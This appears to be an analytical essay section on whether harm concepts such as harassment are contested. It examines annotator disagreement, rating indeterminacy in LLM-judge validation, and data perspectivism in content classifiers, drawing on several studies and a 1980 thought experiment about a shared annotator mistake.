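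Some disagreements went away because Cisco split the category. The rulebook has separate labels for whether anyone intended harm and whether harmful material appeared. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the user intended harm but no harmful material appeared. The reverse happens when a user innocently asks for a summary of an online discussion that turns out to contain abuse. Two people using a single label might argue about whether these conversations are harassment, but could find that they agree when they use two.

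Other disagreements remained even with more than 300 lines of rules, and the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times across all the categories. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that each model usually cited a real provision of the rulebook, but not the same one. For example, one rule might count a slur as a violation while another excused educational uses. A human adjudicator could decide such cases only by using his own view of how suspicious to be of the user. The rulebook's writers can add a rule for every case they find, but they have to decide each case on some basis other than the existing rules.

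### Disputes about the concept and disputes about its measurement

When a classifier gives a surprising verdict, it may be unclear whether to blame the definition or the way someone applied it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the social sciences that keeps these apart. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word such as "harassment".
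2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, with an account of what to look for.
3. The measurement instruments are whatever someone uses to apply the definition, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for annotators.
4. The measurements are the results, for example a count of 100 flagged messages.

A conceptual debate is about whether the explicit definition captures what we wanted from the background concept, while an operational debate is about whether the instruments apply that definition properly. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A company might define it by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. If disabled people object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", the debate is conceptual. An auditor who finds that a bug omits one of the patterns from the total is raising an operational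 problem.

In the case of the thousand messages, supporters of A and B disagree about what harassment is. If the company has already adopted A in writing, the 40 flagged insults are an operational failure, which the engineers can fix without settling that disagreement. But many companies and researchers never write down an explicit definition. According to Wallach and colleagues, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models gave only broad definitions and left crowdworkers to decide the rest, including whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. If a model then does badly on such a test, nobody can tell whether it stereotypes people or only applies the word differently from the workers.

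Wallach and colleagues observe that abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels to check a measurement against. They suggest looking for several kinds of evidence instead, such as whether the results agree with other good measures of the same thing and what consequences the measurement has. They also ask whether the concept is contested, and they think an explicit definition lets people who can't read code join the argument. This approach seems right, and it is useful whichever theory of harm concepts is true. But the framework doesn't provide a way to decide who should win a conceptual debate. Supporters of A and B could both write excellent definitions, build instruments that apply them perfectly and still disagree about the 80 insults.

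The two kinds of debate are also harder to separate in practice than on paper. When a company chooses its annotators, it may partly settle what its definition means, even though the choice looks like a matter of measurement. If the definition mentions "threatening someone's dignity", for example, women and men may apply it differently to the same joke, so the joke's label may depend on whom the company hires.

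### Why annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree when labelling data for classifiers, but their disagreement is evidence that harm concepts are contested only when it is a dispute about a concept. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, studied why annotators disagreed about a collection of Reddit comments. Three annotators had described what each comment implied using a fixed set of questions, such as whether it attributed a situation, a quality or a kind of behaviour to its target. They then went back over 47 English comments and sorted their disagreements by cause.

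For that question, the results were as follows:

| What the annotators found | Share of the 47 comments |
|---|---|
| They had given the same answer | 38% |
| At least one had made an error | 11% |
| Their answers differed but were all correct | 23% |
| They had read the comment differently, and each reading was defensible | 15% |
| They could not fully explain the disagreement in these ways | 13% |

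One comment blamed the Turkish president for turning the country towards religious rule and wondered whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator wrote that Muslim Turks had suffered harm, while the others wrote that the president or his government had behaved badly. The comment implies all of these, so the annotators agreed that nobody was wrong. A computer comparing their answers would still have counted a disagreement. On each question, at least 72 per cent of the comments involved no real disagreement once the annotators had corrected errors and accepted compatible answers.

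In most of the remaining disagreements, each annotator accepted that the others had a valid reading. This resembles Gallie's fifth condition, that rivals appreciate each other's criteria, but the annotators usually differed about what the writer meant, not about where toxicity begins. Schouten and colleagues had limited the exercise to comments on which the annotators already agreed in their answers to the opening questions, including whether the comment might be toxic. The exercise therefore left out the disagreements most like the one between A and B.

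Annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the English annotators scored 0.35 on whether a comment might be toxic, and the average across six languages was 0.42. Nobody has sorted these disagreements by cause. Judging by the 47 comments, a fair number may be slips or differences of interpretation, so they should not all be treated as moral disputes.

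### Items with more than one correct rating

A single annotator may also think that "harassment" and "not harassment" are both reasonable labels for an insult, but the form makes her choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model what happens to such a rating. They were interested in companies that use one language model to judge the output of another and test the judging model by comparing its ratings with people's.

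In the model, each rater has a response set, which contains every answer she considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question it can be "yes", "no" or both. Let *y* be the share of raters whose set contains only "yes", and *b* the share whose set contains both. When the form forces them to choose, suppose that those with both answers pick "yes" with probability *f*. The share of "yes" answers on the form is then

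*Y* = *y* + *f b*.

Suppose 30 per cent of raters think an insult is definitely harassment, 40 per cent think it definitely isn't, and 30 per cent think both labels are reasonable. If the last group chooses at random, *Y* = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the gold label is "not harassment". If they choose "harassment" 90 per cent of the time out of caution, *Y* = 0.57 and the gold label becomes "harassment", although nobody's opinion of the insult has changed.

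It is also impossible to recover raters' response sets (the labels each rater finds reasonable) from forced yes-or-no answers alone. If 45 per cent of raters answer "yes", there may be no undecided raters, or there may be 30 per cent or more. Guerdan and colleagues prove that recovery is possible only if the form has an option for every possible set, such as "maybe" for raters who find both labels reasonable.

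This can make a good classifier look bad. Suppose human raters and a judging model both classify the 80 insults as debatable. When forced to choose, the raters always answer "no" and the model always answers "yes". The model is then scored as making 80 errors, although its assessment of every message matches theirs.

Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. They found that the usual forced-choice tests can lead a company to select a judging model that performs about 30 per cent worse than the one their own method selects. On the toxicity task, the usual tests ranked the best model near the bottom. These results depend partly on assumptions about how often people had found both answers reasonable. Existing collections of human ratings contain only forced choices, so the researchers had to try different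 guesses.

They advise asking raters to give every answer they find reasonable and letting whoever uses the results decide what to do about the debatable cases. A children's website could then block all 80 insults and a political forum could allow them, using the same ratings.

Two answers can both be reasonable when only one is correct, so the proof does not show that a debatable insult has two correct labels. Guerdan and colleagues use "reasonable" and "correct" interchangeably. They attribute the problem to missing context and incomplete definitions, and more context can sometimes settle a case. "I know where you live" is a threat if a stranger sends it and a joke if a brother does, so a rater who doesn't know the sender should tick both boxes. Someone who thinks harm concepts are essentially contested needs cases in which raters would still tick both boxes, or different ones, after learning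 everything about the message.

### Treating each label as a valid perspective

Some researchers no longer try to reduce annotators' labels for an item to a single label. The computer scientist Valerio Basile introduced the idea of data perspectivism in 2020, according to *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022). This approach holds that researchers should preserve each annotator's view of an item. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) reserves the name "strong perspectivism" for projects that keep all the labels when they train or test a classifier. It also warns that keeping them can make the labels less reliable.

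One way to keep them is to train on soft labels. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, the target is 2/3 instead of 1, and the penalty becomes

−(2/3) log *p* − (1/3) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = 2/3. The score then predicts how many annotators would call the comment sexist. It is easy to misread as the probability that the comment is sexist, which is a different thing unless annotators' votes settle the matter. Another way is to train the model to predict each annotator's label separately, so that it also records who disagreed.

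When Bazaid and Zubiaga tried both methods on the Arabic comments, overall scores hardly changed. With soft labels, predictions matched the annotators more closely on comments they had disagreed about, but less closely on comments where they had been unanimous. Neither method reliably identified which comments were contested. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, had more success on a different task, identifying the values behind political arguments. Models trained directly to predict disagreement did far better than models that predicted each annotator's answer and then compared them. A company could use a model that predicts disagreement directly to send debatable messages to a human moderator.

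In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) apply perspectivism to individual users. Their system learns from what a person flags, keeps separate thresholds for insults, violence and other features, and hides new messages accordingly. It predicted users' own judgments up to 32 per cent more accurately than systems that treat everyone alike.

Using each person's own threshold seems right for deciding what to show them, because they are the authority on what they would rather not read. It works less well for deciding whether a message is harassment. If a woman flags a polite message from a former colleague and he sees nothing wrong with it, the system can hide it from her and show it to him. But a company deciding whether to suspend his account can't apply both thresholds. It needs one answer that it can justify to both of them.

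### When annotators share a mistake

Suppose an English newspaper in 1980 trains a classifier to find every report of rape in its archive. Its three annotators all label reports of husbands forcing their wives to have sex as "not rape". They never disagree, and the classifier learns their labels so well that it makes no errors on the test. A realist will say that the annotators and the classifier were all wrong, and that neither the test score nor the annotators' agreement gave any sign of it. In the earlier formula, *d* is zero and *s* may be large. Perspectivist methods wouldn't have helped, because they preserve disagreement among annotators and here there was none.

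Perspectivists can reply that the newspaper chose the wrong annotators. Fleisig and colleagues note that people often treat an annotator who is far from the average as biased. But she may belong to the group that a message targets and know more about its context than the others, in which case the average is biased. If the newspaper had hired women whose husbands had forced them, some might have objected.

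This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it must give up the idea that every label is equally valid, because it assumes that some annotators are better placed to notice something. A realist can say that they notice the wrong itself. A defender of contestedness can say that they know more about what the act is like for the victim, and that any reasonable ranking of the features of rape must take account of that experience. Either way, the newspaper would be treating their labels as evidence and would need to ask for their reasons as well as their labels.

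Perspectivists might also ask how the realist knows that everyone was mistaken. She can only find the boundary of rape by judging cases, so she seems to be just another annotator. This shows that she could be wrong too, but not that there is nothing to be wrong about. Against the marital exemption, she can argue that the lack of consent explains the wrong and that marriage doesn't change this, and the annotators would have had to answer that argument. But a company can't train a classifier to avoid a shared mistake that nobody suspects. The most it can do is keep the original messages and the annotators' reasons, so that people who later find the mistake can relabel the messages.

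Perspectivists also need some way to exclude labels. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines *subjectivity* as an item having several valid answers, and an annotator who misunderstood the instructions or stopped paying attention hasn't given one of them. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes a proposal to ask annotators for explanations, which can help distinguish mistakes from real disagreements. Researchers can also include a few items so clear that anyone paying attention would label them correctly.

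These checks catch carelessness, but not bad moral judgment. Suppose an annotator carefully reads a series of threats to a female journalist and marks them "not harassment", explaining that women who write about politics should expect this. He has understood the messages and the instructions, and his view is a perspective. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, observe that most work on fairness in this field describes how models treat different annotators rather than how they should. A company that leaves out his label needs a reason besides his being outnumbered, because the woman who objected in 1980 would have been outnumbered too.
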